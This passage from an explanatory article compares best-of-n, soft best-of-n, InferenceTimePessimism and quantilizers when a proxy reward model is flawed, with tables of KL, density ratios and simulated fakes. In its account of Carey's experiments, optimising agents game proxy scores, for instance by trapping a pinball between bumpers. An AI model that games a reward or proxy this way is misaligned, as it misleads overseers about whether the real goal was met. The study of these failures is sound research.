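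The second test followed the 2022 design, with a gold reward model and small proxies trained on its labels. In some runs, Khalaf and colleagues added errors to a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between human judges. Where stronger selection eventually lowered the gold score, tuning found a setting close to the one that maximized it. Some proxies were so poor that the best choice was not to select at all. The method's main drawback is that someone has to supply the true scores at least once.

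We could use the same data to choose q for a quantilizer. Lowering q removes the outcomes just above the cutoff, so it helps only while those outcomes have a lower average true score than everything the quantilizer keeps. The best q is where the two averages are equal.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, start from a different assumption about the error. They suppose that the proxy's mean squared error over the base distribution is at most ε². This allows large errors on a few answers as long as the average is small. They measure how far a rule departs from the base by its coverage coefficient C, the average density ratio over the rule's own draws. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

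average size of the error on selected answers ≤ ε × √C.

C is 37.2 for the 2.69% quantilizer and 50.3 for best-of-100, so the limits are 6.1ε and 7.1ε. If we trust the reward model to be accurate on average, best-of-100's limit is only about 16% higher than the quantilizer's at equal KL, compared with a factor of e for an arbitrary hidden cost. The rule that gives the one-in-a-million event a 31% chance has the same KL, but its limit is about 306ε.

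Huang and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this kind of loss entirely, because every method in some cases falls short of some rule with coverage at most C by at least ε√C/4. They find that best-of-n can be optimal with a well-chosen n, but only under a strict condition on how well the base covers good answers, and that it gets worse once n passes a critical value.

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, penalises C instead of KL. The density ratio that maximises the average score minus a multiple of C is zero below a cutoff score and rises linearly with the score above it. This resembles a quantilizer that gives slightly more weight to higher-scoring outcomes. On grade-school maths problems, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell as n grew, for several base models. InferenceTimePessimism's accuracy levelled off instead, because extra samples only help it to approximate a fixed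 target.

*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* tests soft best-of-n with a strong and a weak reward model. A small language model, OLMo-2 1B, answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. The researchers drew up to 256 replies per prompt, selected one using one of the reward models, and had another language model judge how harmless it was. With the weak reward model, ordinary best-of-n got worse at large n, and soft best-of-n reduced this decline. The effect was small, since all scores with the weak reward model were within a few hundredths of 0.5.

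Softening works partly by lowering the largest density ratio. The researchers replaced each reward score with its rank before weighting the replies by exp(β × score). At n = 100 and β = 8, the top-ranked reply is about 8 times as likely as under the base, instead of 100 times. The KL also falls, so the selection is weaker as well as safer. The paper's theory suggests softening when the reward model is unreliable, and ordinary best-of-n when it has no errors.

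### Tests of quantilizers

Carey's experiments are the most direct test of quantilizers with a wrong score. They used three simulated tasks, each with a proxy score that an agent could exploit:

| Task | Proxy score | What the optimising agent did | Human demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | How far right the car is | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing | 901 |
| Hopper | How far the robot leans forward | Leaned forward and fell over | 3,835 |
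| Video Pinball | Points in the game | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | 380 |

The true objectives were to finish quickly, to hop far without falling, and to score points without the bumper trick. Carey compared quantilizers with reinforcement-learning agents that maximised the proxy score and with networks that imitated all the demonstrations.

The quantilizers beat the optimising agents on the true objective in all three tasks, but their results against plain imitation were much weaker. In Hopper, the 1% quantilizer was substantially better than imitation, while quantilizers with a larger q were barely better than imitation. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The abstract's claim that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is therefore true for the optimising agents, but for imitation it is true only in Hopper.

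Taylor's guarantee applies only to Video Pinball, where the missing part of the score is always a penalty. Quantilizers did best in Hopper, where the guarantee does not apply, so the experiments are a weak test of the theorem. Small samples may explain some of the disappointing results, since the top 1% of the pinball demonstrations is only about four games. Carey did not measure KL divergence or test best-of-n.

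### A comparison that nobody seems to have run

No published experiment appears to compare quantilizers with best-of-n at the same KL, but one would not be hard to run. Khalaf and colleagues had 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts, and every answer had both a gold and a proxy score. Averaging the gold scores of the top fraction q of answers by proxy score would give the quantilizer's result, and the weighted average used in WebGPT would give best-of-n's.

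Until someone does this, we can at least calculate what would happen with a simple flaw. Suppose the true value of an outcome equals its proxy rank, except that the top 0.1% are fakes with a true value of zero. Each row of this table compares two rules with the same KL:

| KL in nats | n | q | True value, best-of-n | True value, quantilizer | Fakes, best-of-n | Fakes, quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
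| 0.64 | 4 | 52.9% | 0.796 | 0.733 | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| 1.84 | 16 | 16.0% | 0.925 | 0.914 | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| 3.17 | 64 | 4.2% | 0.923 | 0.955 | 6.2% | 2.4% |
| 3.62 | 100 | 2.7% | 0.895 | 0.949 | 9.5% | 3.7% |
| 5.91 | 1,000 | 0.27% | 0.367 | 0.631 | 63.2% | 36.8% |
| 7.29 | 4,000 | 0.07% | 0.018 | 0 | 98.2% | 100% |

At low KL, fakes are rare under both rules, and best-of-n has the higher true value because its picks rank higher on average. As KL grows, the quantilizer's smaller density ratio at the top matters more. The quantilizer's true value peaks at 0.955, at q = 4.5%, while best-of-n's peaks at 0.938, at n = 31. The quantilizer loses its advantage only when its cutoff is almost inside the fake group and both rules return fakes more than 90% of the time.

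The result reverses if the fakes are slightly lower in the ranking. When their ranks are between 0.975 and 0.99, the 2.69% quantilizer returns one 56% of the time, and best-of-100 only 29% of the time. Best-of-100 often picks something ranked above the fakes, while the quantilizer is equally likely to return anything above its cutoff. A designer who expects the worst errors at the very top of the ranking, where a maximiser would select them, therefore has reason to prefer the quantilizer.
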